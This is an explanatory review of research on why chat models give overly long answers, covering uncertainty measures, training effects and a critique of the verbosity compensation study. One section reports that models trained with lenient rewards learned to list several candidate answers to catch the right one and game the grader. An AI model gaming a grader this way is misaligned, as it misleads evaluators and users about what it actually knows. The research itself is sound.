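# Uncertainty compensation as an explanation for verbose answers from fine-tuned language models

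## Three explanations for answers that run too long

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often write more than a question needs. They restate the question, add caveats or offer further help, sometimes even when the user has asked for a short answer. The extra text takes time to read and costs money, because most providers charge by the amount of text. One proposed explanation is uncertainty compensation, in which the model adds text because it is uncertain of the answer. Two rival explanations are that the model selects too much content from the start and that it fails to stop.

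Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?", which one word settles, and three invented replies that use more than one.

Uncertainty compensation would produce answers like "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra", which list several candidates without committing to one because none stands out. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) proposed a link of this kind in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* and called it verbosity compensation.

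Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might reply, "Australia is a federation of six states, which united in 1901. Sydney and Melbourne both wanted the seat of government, so the country built a new city for it. The capital is Canberra." Nothing in the reply suggests doubt, but it gives history before the answer. This is planning overshoot, in which a model selects more content than the request needs before reaching a sufficient answer.

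Stopping persistence is when a model keeps writing after it has given a sufficient answer. For example, the response "Canberra. Autumn is a pleasant time to visit, and I can suggest an itinerary if you like." is complete after one word. *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (Han, 2026), a controlled fine-tuning study, distinguishes extra text before a sufficient answer from extra text after it.

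### Length is not verbosity

Verbosity is text beyond what a correct and sufficient answer needs, so a reply of several paragraphs to a request for a history of Canberra would be long without being verbose. Measuring verbosity therefore requires a reference point. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum sufficient answer to each question in its benchmark, meaning the shortest response that is still correct, clear and complete. A reply's score is the number of characters by which it exceeds that baseline, or zero if it does not exceed it.

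The baseline has to be so short that removing any token would damage its correctness or clarity. Borisov and colleagues revised or dropped questions on which reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. This standard works for questions about capitals, chemical symbols and one-line commands, but much less well for "explain why Canberra became the capital", where two sensible people could defend answers of very different lengths.

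Excess length also doesn't show why an answer is too long. The reply "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" is only 21 characters longer than the baseline "Canberra", a much smaller excess than that of the travel advice, yet it is the worst of the three answers. The character count doesn't show that this reply fails to answer the question, or where the extra text is in a reply.

### How a chat model writes, and how it stops

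A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set this out formally: the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it,

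$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The next token can be chosen by sampling, a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. As it approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Neither procedure revises earlier tokens, so once a reply to the question about Australia's capital opens with "Australia is a federation", the rest has to continue from those words.

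Stopping works the same way. The vocabulary contains an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the answer ends when the software picks it. Baptista and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, a puzzle about a man who drives the same road in opposite directions on two days, and asked for only a yes or a no. The model output "Yes" followed immediately by the EOS token. When they also asked for a step-by-step explanation, it produced a long argument based on the intermediate value theorem, with mathematical errors.

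*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that the EOS probability after a given string of words is the probability that a text beginning with those words ends there. If 60 in 100 sampled replies beginning "Canberra" end right after that word, the EOS probability at that point is about 0.6. A chat model may have more than one stop token. According to *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026), two versions of a model can accept the same pair of stop tokens but tend to end with different ones, so a researcher who wants the probability of stopping should add up the probabilities of all the stop tokens.

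The EOS token is one of the possible next tokens at each step, and training determines how likely it is to be chosen. This procedure has no separate check for whether the answer is already good enough.

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, mostly from the internet. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts a large base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and gets George W. Bush followed by a drift of loosely related facts about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Two further kinds of training turn such a model into an assistant:

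- Supervised fine-tuning uses written target answers. For each prompt, training raises the probability of the target's tokens one by one, normally including the end token. In an exercise that Lambert describes, a base model with 1 billion parameters rambles and repeats the prompt at first; after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that end cleanly.
- Preference training uses comparisons. People, or other models, choose the better of two answers, and in the common version a reward model learns to give the chosen answer $y_c$ a higher score $r$ than the rejected answer $y_r$, with the probability of the choice modelled as $\sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Further training then pushes the chat model towards answers that score well.

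Both supervised fine-tuning and preference training can teach padding. If the target answers in fine-tuning usually end with tips, the end token becomes likely only after the tips. Preference training compares whole answers, so when an answer wins for its accuracy, its unnecessary sentences are reinforced too. Human raters also disproportionately favour longer outputs, and reward models can exploit that tendency, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes. Even Lambert's example of a concise reply from a fully trained model names Bush and then adds the dates of his two terms, which the prompt did not request.

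### Putting a number on doubt

Calling a model unsure describes its probabilities or the disagreement among its repeated answers, and doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. The most common measure of uncertainty is token entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$th possible next token. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Another measure, the top-two margin, is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens.

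| Next token | Peaked distribution | Flat distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Sydney | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Token entropy | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| Top-two margin | 0.96 | 0 |
| Perplexity if the reply is "Canberra" | 1.03 | 4 |

Two distributions can have the same margin but different entropies. If a model splits all its probability evenly between Canberra and Sydney, the margin is 0, as in the flat case, but the entropy is only 1 bit.

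Perplexity looks at the tokens the model actually wrote and ignores how the remaining probability is divided. It is the inverse of their average probability, where the average is a geometric mean:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}.$$

A perplexity of 4 means the written tokens were, on average, as surprising as a pick from four equally likely options. If the model drew "Sydney" from the peaked distribution, which has a 1% chance, perplexity would rise to 100 while the entropy stayed at 0.24 bits. For a whole answer, researchers commonly average the entropy over all its tokens, a measure that *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) sets out.

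Some uncertainty about the next token is normal, because several continuations are often valid even in a well-constrained sentence. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) equates 3 to 5 bits of uncertainty per token with a perplexity of 8 to 32. Higher perplexity may reflect a larger number of valid continuations rather than ignorance.

### Doubt about what?

Uncertainty compensation is a claim about answer uncertainty, meaning doubt over which answer is right. Token probabilities mix this with doubt over wording, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. If a model always names Canberra as Australia's capital but is equally likely to begin with "Canberra", "The capital is" or "It's", its entropy at the first token is about 1.6 bits, all of it from the choice of wording. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*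 (2026) makes the same objection to low-compute token-level measures, since a model may split its probability between phrasings that mean the same thing.

One remedy is semantic entropy. The researcher samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so differences in phrasing don't affect the result. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples, however, gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. Five draws from a distribution with zero entropy would all be the same, so the samples presumably came from a different setting, such as a higher temperature. Even so, the example shows that token entropy can indicate certainty on a question where semantic entropy indicates uncertainty.

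An answer can also run long because it is unclear what the user wants. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two good answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state, and even a model that has both facts right may not be able to tell which one the user means. A reply that gives both is longer but not verbose, since the question leaves the choice open. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) defines this uncertainty as the expected gain from learning the user's intent, and separates it from gaps in the model's knowledge and from any remaining randomness.

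The usual uncertainty scores are poor at detecting this kind of doubt. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models tend to pick one reading of an underspecified question and answer it with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores are lower than for questions they get wrong. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet overwhelmingly answered directly when given only the question.

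High token entropy alongside a long answer could reflect only a choice of phrasing, and low entropy does not show that the request was clear. Token entropy alone is therefore weak evidence about uncertainty compensation.

### What each explanation predicts

If uncertainty compensation is right, a model should produce more surplus text when it is less certain of the answer, and less when it gains the missing knowledge, provided the question and instructions stay the same. Planning overshoot predicts surplus text before the sufficient answer, including on questions the model answers correctly and consistently. Stopping persistence predicts that a model will often keep writing when it is given a finished, sufficient answer as if it had written that answer itself.

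The three explanations can overlap. Uncertainty compensation is a proposed cause, whereas planning overshoot and stopping persistence describe where the extra text arises, and uncertainty can act in either place. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia and has no clear favourite, the most likely first token may be one that opens a general overview, in which case uncertainty has affected the plan. Uncertainty can also affect the decision to stop, as when the reply begins "Canberra" but the alternatives keep enough weight to make "although many people assume it is Sydney" more probable than the end token. Both patterns can equally arise without uncertainty, from target answers that always supplied background or always closed with an offer of help. Finding extra text after the answer therefore does not rule uncertainty out, and finding uncertainty in a long answer does not show that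 it caused the length.

The right fix depends on the cause. If models ramble because they are uncertain, users have reason to check a long reply, and better knowledge, from a stronger model or a supplied document, should shorten it. Otherwise, length is a poor guide to reliability, and developers need to change the training targets, the reward or the stopping rule.

Training pressure alone can greatly change answer length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), preference training with a standard method raised Qwen3-8B's average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Training the same starting model with a reward rescaled to discourage padding left the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. Remedies applied during generation are less precise. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) reports that instructions to be brief control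 length inconsistently across models, and that forced early stopping can break off sentences or structured content. Combining the instructions with a guarded stopping rule gave better answers for a similar number of tokens.

A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. Cutting the travel advice after "Canberra" loses nothing, but cutting "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" after the first city leaves "Sydney", a wrong answer that sounds more certain than the list did.

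## How uncertainty could lengthen an answer, and the study that proposed it

Uncertainty compensation needs some process that turns doubt into extra words, because doubt alone doesn't lengthen an answer. If a model splits its probability evenly between Canberra and Sydney, the software can pick either city and the EOS token can follow, which gives a one-word guess. Doubt might lengthen the answer by changing its opening word, or the model might list several candidates because training rewarded it for including the right one.

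### A safe opening word

Zhang and colleagues proposed the opening-word account in their 2024 preprint. Suppose a reply about Australia's capital can open with a city's name or with "The", as in "The capital is", and that "The" has the same probability whether or not the model has learned the answer.

| First token | Model that knows | Model that is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.65 | 0.25 |
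| Sydney | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| The | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the model's uncertainty is low, greedy decoding picks "Canberra", and the answer can end there. When uncertainty is high, greedy decoding picks "The" because the cities split the remaining probability. An answer cannot grammatically end with "The", so the EOS probability after it is close to zero and the model continues the answer.

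The effect depends on how the software picks tokens. With sampling, "The" would open 30% of the replies in both columns, so uncertainty would lengthen answers only if it made that opener more likely. The opener also only postpones the choice, since after "The capital is" the model still has to name a city. This process can easily explain a few extra words, but it less easily explains three extra paragraphs.

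The direct evidence for uncertainty compensation is six answers by llama-3-8b, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to questions about research papers. Asked for the average length of the sentences in a dataset, the model replied "Average sentence length: 16.5 words", but the correct figure was 15.5. The five most likely first tokens were "Average" (0.48), a quotation mark (0.29), "15" (0.18), "9" (0.03) and "average" (0.02), for an entropy of about 1.75 bits. When the model answered another question concisely and correctly with "34,432", the first token, "34", had a probability of 0.98, and the entropy was about 0.18 bits. The five values sum to 1 in each example, so they probably leave out the rest of the vocabulary.

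Much of the uncertainty in these examples may be about wording. In the sentence-length example, openings without a number have a total probability of 0.79, and "15" is five times as likely as "9". The correct answer also starts with "15", so the model might have done better by opening with a number. Another verbose reply, "13 times larger", was in quotation marks. Its most likely first tokens were the quotation mark (0.59) and "13" (0.36), which could well begin the same answer with and without the punctuation. Only the remaining verbose example, where "+", "7", "96" and "97" are candidates for the start of an accuracy figure, clearly involves uncertainty about the answer.

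### Listing candidates to include the right one

Suppose a model's three leading candidate answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct, and only one can be correct. Naming only the most likely one gives the reply a 0.4 chance of containing the correct answer, while listing all three raises that chance to 0.9, the sum of the three probabilities.

Whether this pays depends on the grader. A lenient grader gives full credit to any reply that contains the right answer, while exact match requires the reply to be the right answer and nothing else. The F1 score lies between them: it is twice the number of words that the reply shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. For one-word candidates, the expected scores are:

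| Candidates listed | Credit for containing the answer | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Three | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |

Here, listing a second candidate raises the expected F1, but adding a third does not. If the most likely candidate had a probability of 0.9 and the next 0.06, listing both would lower the expected F1 from 0.9 to 0.64. Training on F1 therefore rewards listing several candidates only when the model is unsure, as uncertainty compensation requires. Under the lenient grader, adding the second candidate raises even the confident model's expected score, from 0.9 to 0.96, so the model could learn to list several candidates all the time.

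*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) deliberately creates this incentive. It trains a model to write a set of distinct candidate answers in one response. When only one answer is correct, the reward equals pass@K, a standard score that counts a success if any of K attempts is right.

Other researchers ran into the incentive while training models to use search engines. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reports that rewarding responses for containing the right answer often made them long, with extraneous information. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw a model write excessively long answers that raised its chance of including the correct one, and they switched to an F1 reward to stop this. They blame an exact-match reward, but strict exact match would not reward a long answer that only contains the correct one, so their check presumably accepted a match inside a longer text.

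F1 seems to leave a weaker version of the problem. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), the average answer length early in training was 2.85 with F1 and 2.42 with exact match, a difference of about 18%. The problem can also affect evaluation. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) warns that a model can exploit a grader by giving several off-target answers alongside the correct one.

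These experiments show that a reward can teach a model to write more in order to include the right answer. They don't show that the models did so more often when they were unsure. Ordinary chat training also uses a different grader, a person who compares two replies and may well mark down one that lists "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra".

### The verbosity compensation study

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models of 2024 from six families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3. All of them are several generations old now. The models answered 2,359 questions from five datasets:

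- Qasper has questions about research papers on language processing.
- LongBench, as used here, combines three sets of questions that require facts from several passages.
- NarrativeQA covers whole books and film scripts.
- NQ30 hides the answer in the middle of 30 documents.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, rewritten so that the options serve only as hints.

The preprint kept only questions whose reference answer had fewer than four words. The prompt told the model to use a single phrase, to answer in three words, and not to repeat the question or explain the answer. Any reply of more than three tokens counted as verbose.

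For six combinations of model and dataset, the researchers then read the verbose answers that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types.

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
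| Enumerating | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Verbose detail | Which NFL player holds the 40-yard dash record? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Verbose format | What types of activities occur in …? | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" |

The types of verbosity varied a great deal. Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly repeated the question on MMLU (67.86% of the annotated answers), but on Qasper the most common type was enumeration (47.62%).

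The examples also show how strict the rule was. "Pig, donkey, rabbit" has exactly three words, as the prompt asked, but it seems to have failed because the commas counted as tokens. The quotation marks around "Disappearances folklore" seem to have had the same effect.

Most of the verbose answers were only slightly too long. On Qasper, GPT-4o's roughly 159 verbose answers exceeded the three-token limit by 207 tokens in total, or about 1.3 tokens each. Mistral-7b, a small open model, averaged about 2.1. The study therefore deals mainly with answers that use a short phrase where a name would do, which are quite different from chat replies that add unrequested background and offer further help.

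To see whether verbose answers were worse, Zhang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. The gap $\Delta$ is the average recall of the concise answers $C$ minus that of the verbose answers $V$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{C} \frac{|r \cap y|}{|y|} \;-\; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{V} \frac{|r \cap y|}{|y|},$$

where $r$ is the reply and $y$ the reference answer. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, and a longer reply has more chances to include the right ones. If length made no other difference, verbose answers should score slightly better.

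Verbose answers usually scored worse than concise ones. The average gap was 12.07 percentage points, and it was widest on Qasper, at 20.34 points. The largest gap on Qasper was for llama3-70b, whose recall was 55.79% when concise and 28.19% when verbose. Verbose answers scored better in seven of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Four of those were on NarrativeQA and included all three Gemini models, with Gemini 1.5 Flash scoring 9.43 points higher.

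Two smaller experiments covered longer outputs. In one, two models reasoned step by step on 100 questions from each of two datasets, and a response counted as verbose if any step had about ten tokens or more. Recall was 10.62 to 24.54 points higher for concise responses than for verbose ones. In the other, two Llama 3 models planned trips, and the differences were 11.56 and 16.94 points. The rule for these tasks is biased, because a problem that needs more steps gives a response more chances to count as verbose.

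### The uncertainty result and the proposed remedy

Zhang and colleagues examined the link with uncertainty in four of the 14 models. They computed perplexity for three open ones: mistral-7b, mixtral-8x7b and llama-3-8b. The provider of the fourth, gpt-3.5-turbo, does not release the model, so they used a score that needs only the text of several sampled answers. To compute it, they treated each answer as a point in a graph, linked similar answers, and summed the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links. The score is high when the answers fall into many separate groups.

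Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four models, with a sharp increase at around three tokens. The abstract describes higher uncertainty across all five datasets, but the published curves average the datasets together, so readers can't check each one. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* also found that many uncertainty scores depend on response length.

The proposed remedy is a cascade, in which a weaker model answers first and, if its answer is verbose, a stronger model answers instead. With mistral-7b followed by GPT-4o, 16.60% of the Qasper answers were verbose, compared with 63.81% for mistral-7b alone and 31.79% for GPT-4o alone. Each of the three pairs the researchers tried had a lower average rate of verbose answers than either of its models alone.

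This works as a practical fix, but it doesn't test the uncertainty explanation, because discarding long answers and asking again would reduce their number whatever their cause.

A related, more informative experiment passed a question from mistral-7b to GPT-4o when mistral-7b's answer was verbose. This gave better results for the money than using the answer's perplexity to decide. Length thus carried some information about bad answers that perplexity did not. This may be because perplexity is a poor measure of uncertainty, or because verbose answers are worse for other reasons.

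### A second version, and some figures that don't add up

*Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025), a revised paper, appeared at a workshop on uncertainty in language processing in November 2025. It dropped the request for three words and replaced the three-token rule with a judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compared each reply with the reference answer and labeled it verbose or not. The judge's labels matched the researchers' own on 93 of 100 answers.

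In the workshop version, the average recall gap fell to 8.57 points, and nine of 69 combinations had the reversed sign. A couple of combinations look like failed runs. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash's overall recall on NarrativeQA was 39.80% in the preprint and 1.98% in the workshop version. The missing seventieth combination is mixtral-8x7b on MMLU, for which the preprint gave the same figures as for that model on NQ30, probably because of a copying error. The main finding still holds after the change of method, but the gap is a little over two-thirds of its original size.

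The figures for how often models are verbose are less reliable, and both versions contain these errors:

- The text gives mistral-7b an average rate of 74.19%, but its five rates in the cascade results average 53.6%. A separate table prints 14.20% for NarrativeQA where the cascade results have 41.40%, and that row averages 48.2%. The wrong average also inflates the figure for open models, which should be about 36.9% and not 39.80%. Closed models averaged 28.96%.
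- The abstract has the cascade cutting verbosity on Qasper from 63.81% to 16.16%. The second number is the average over all five datasets, and the Qasper figure is 16.60%.
- A rate of 50.40% for "GPT-4" belongs to GPT-4o on NarrativeQA alone. Its average was 29.39%.

Another problem with the workshop version is that it changed how verbosity is detected but did not update the table of verbosity rates. Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall for concise and verbose answers, so the share of answers the new judge called verbose can be calculated from the published recalls. For mistral-7b on Qasper, recall is 56.42% overall, 63.23% for concise answers and 44.84% for verbose ones, which implies that about 37% of the answers were verbose, but the table still lists 63.81%.

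### Hard questions as a common cause

The study observed which answers were long, wrong or had high uncertainty scores, but it did not make a model less certain and then check whether its answers grew longer. A hard question could make the model uncertain, make mistakes more likely and take more words to answer. Uncertainty and length could therefore rise together even if uncertainty does not lengthen answers.

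Zhang and colleagues found that llama-3-8b was verbose in 45.83% of its Qasper replies that contained digits and 52.63% of those that didn't. They attribute the difference to questions about numbers being less open-ended.

They also tried to rule out differences between questions by pooling the answers of all 14 models, and the gaps remained, at 6.10 to 16.22 points. But the verbose answers in such a pool can still come disproportionately from hard questions or weak models. A better comparison would sample many answers from one model to one question and compare the concise ones with the verbose ones.

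The cascade results allow a rough check on how much the question matters. If the two models in a pair were verbose on unrelated questions, the rate after the cascade should equal the product of their separate rates. Averaged over the five datasets, the comparison looks like this:

| Pair of models | Verbose after the cascade, if unrelated | Verbose after the cascade, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b, then GPT-4o | 15.1% | 16.16% |
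| Llama-3-8b, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.3% | 10.82% |
| Gemma-2-9b, then Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 11.61% |

In two of the pairs, both models gave verbose answers to the same questions about one and a half times as often as chance would predict, so something about the question clearly contributes. It could be an awkward topic that needs a longer phrase, or a fact that neither model learned. The second explanation would be consistent with uncertainty compensation.

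The five types don't settle whether uncertainty causes verbosity either. The researchers classified only verbose answers that were at least partly wrong, so their classification doesn't show whether correct verbose answers follow the same patterns. Some of the examples also show no sign of doubt. One of them, "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds", names one man and gives a time to the hundredth of a second.

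When the researchers cut llama-3-8b's verbose Qasper answers to their first four tokens, recall dropped only from 44.93% to 43.13%. If the model was adding candidates to catch the right answer, as the coverage argument suggests, it rarely succeeded. The test is weak, though, because most verbose answers in the study were so short that the cut can't have removed much.

Other research has also found it hard to separate the effects of difficulty, length and error. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sampled ten responses to each question and called a question easy if all ten were correct and hard if none were. Longer responses tended to be less accurate, most clearly on a set of mathematics problems. The paper does not establish whether the model detected the harder problems and wrote more, or whether the extra length itself caused mistakes.

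Length can cause errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested this by requesting biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the facts were correct when the request was for 100 words, 92.2% when it was for 200, and 90.5% when it was for around 500. In this experiment the added length led to the errors, whereas under uncertainty compensation a model writes more because it doesn't know the answer. Accuracy fell by only 4 points for a fivefold increase in length, so length is unlikely to explain much of a 12-point gap between answers that differ by a word or two.

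### What models write when their knowledge runs out

A related paper, which Zhang and colleagues cite, does manipulate uncertainty. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than they could have learned, or than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Another asked for 25 manga by an artist the researchers had invented.

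They called the results fallback behaviours and distinguished three kinds. A model may repeat an item it has already given. It may produce degenerate text, which follows a repetitive pattern or rephrases earlier sentences. Or it may hallucinate, inventing plausible but false items.

More capable models tended to hallucinate where less capable ones repeated themselves. For the invented artists and similar cases, the share of made-up items rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Within a list, models usually gave correct items first, then false ones, then repeats. This pattern would rarely arise from random ordering ($p < 10^{-8}$ for every model and dataset tested).

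This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that missing knowledge changes what a model writes. It is weaker evidence that missing knowledge changes how much the model writes, because the prompt fixed the length by requiring 25 items.

Ivgi and colleagues also removed the number from the prompt, which left the models free to stop, but they still kept going. Larger models in the Pythia family averaged 9.7 repeats and 6.2 false items, while smaller ones averaged 16.4 repeats and 2.9 false items. But Pythia models are base models that have not been trained to end an answer, so they might keep going even after a list they can reproduce perfectly. Models with instruction training produced the EOS token more often and gave fewer facts. Llama 3 70B in particular often stopped early or changed the subject instead of padding its answer.

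When the researchers told instruction-trained models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, nearly all of the models hallucinated more than before.

Ivgi and colleagues point out that once a model has settled into a fallback, the fallback itself may make certain tokens very likely. This matters for testing uncertainty compensation with token probabilities. A model that is repeating an earlier item could assign high probability to each word of it, so its entropy would be low at the very point where it had run out of knowledge.

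### Evidence since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the verbosity compensation study on newer models. The closest later studies test parts of the idea.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) examined conversations in which the model receives a task over several turns. Longer responses were associated with worse performance on five of six tasks. The paper ranked responses by length within each combination of model and instruction, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't easily explain the result. This comparison is therefore better controlled than the one behind the original recall gap. However, the paper didn't measure uncertainty, and it suggests that length leads to worse performance because longer responses contain more assumptions, which confuse the model in later turns.

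*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedging, the kind of extra wording that most resembles human hesitation. As expected, models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging was barely better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones (an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). A wrong answer is also not the same as an uncertain one, since a model can be consistently and confidently mistaken. If models do compensate for uncertainty, they mostly do it in ways other than hedging.

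Han's controlled fine-tuning study is further evidence against the hypothesis, because the long responses from a model trained not to under-answer were often more confident.

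## Whether longer answers are less certain, and how length distorts the measurement

Uncertainty compensation predicts that a model will be less certain of its longer answers. Researchers have mostly tested a related claim, that longer answers are more often wrong, because they can check answers against a key but have no such reference for a model's certainty. That claim is fairly well supported. The prediction about certainty is harder to test because many uncertainty scores change with the length of the text even when the model's certainty doesn't.

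### Wrong answers tend to be longer

Most of the recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) gave three of these models 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, ranging from trivia to olympiad mathematics. On every benchmark, the median wrong response was longer than the median right one, 1.33 to 4.79 times as long. These ratios pool the three models, so they may partly reflect a weaker model that also writes more.

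Length predicted errors within each model too. The average AUROC across the three models was 0.686, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong response was longer than a randomly chosen right one about 69% of the time.

*ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing responses to the same problem. Two small DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, answered each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. The comparison included only problems with both right and wrong responses among the ten. Wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. The verbosity compensation study did not make this kind of comparison.

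The result doesn't show whether mistakes lengthen the responses or length causes the mistakes. Any response cut off by a token limit would also count as both long and wrong.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, also found that the link remains after adjusting for difficulty, and after adjusting for a length bias in GRPO, a common method of training models to reason. They argue that reasoning training makes length a useful signal. Their AUROCs were 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and only 0.56 to 0.60 for base models.

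Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that explanation. The study tested two sizes of Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and four other open models. This gave four sets of results with reasoning and four without, and the Qwen3 comparisons differed only in whether reasoning was on. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the AUROC of length averaged 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The highest value, 0.929, was for Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training.

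Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the format of the answers. Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, on which response length varies little. In Althoubi's data, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. The multiple-choice range contains all of Devic and colleagues' figures.

Length also transferred badly between benchmarks. In all eight sets of results, its AUROC was lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. Two of the four were multiple choice, so the change of format probably explains part of the loss. The strength of the link depends heavily on the task, so a user can't assume that a long answer to a new kind of question is doubtful.

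On some tasks the link is absent or slightly reversed. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did a little better when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an F1 score of 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 in the longest. The effect was weak. The correlation was statistically significant in only two models and was below 0.2 in both.

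### When length looks like doubt

The way researchers grade answers can also create or hide a link with length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that asks for long answers about Wikipedia topics. Answers are graded by F1, which combines precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by 32 and capped at 1. An answer with ten claims, all of them supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/32, so its F1 is 0.48. Scores below 0.5 count as errors, so this answer would be marked as an error only because it is short.

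The same study compared 46 uncertainty scores with the hallucinations of three older open models on four tasks. The association varied widely and was often weak, so even a strong link between length and error wouldn't show that longer answers are less certain.

Hedging words show how length can be mistaken for doubt. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 responses, and the count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. After a correction for response length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. The count had mostly been measuring length, since a 10,000-token response has more room for such words than a 1,000-token one.

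*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) measured hedges per thousand characters and also controlled for length. On one set of tasks, hedges were denser in wrong responses than in right ones ($p < 0.001$), but on a second set the difference was not significant ($p = 0.33$). Hedging may therefore carry some information beyond length, though much less than the raw counts suggest.

### Long reasoning can be useful work

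A reasoning trace may be long because the problem takes more work, rather than because it is padded. Suppose a model checks whether 8,633 is prime by dividing by each prime in turn. It needs 24 divisions to find that $8{,}633 = 89 \times 97$, but only one for 8,634, which is even. The first trace is far longer, although the model can be equally sure in both cases that the number is not prime.

Nobody has a good baseline for judging how much of a reasoning trace is verbose. The minimum sufficient answer to the question about 8,633 is one word, but a model that wrote only that word might well get it wrong. How much working a model needs to write depends on the problem, the method, and how much the model can do without writing it down.

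Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with and without reasoning shows how much the extra text can help. Each model answered every problem eight times. Averaged over two model sizes and five benchmarks, the models got fewer than half of their attempts right on 36.9% of problems without reasoning, compared with 13.6% with it.

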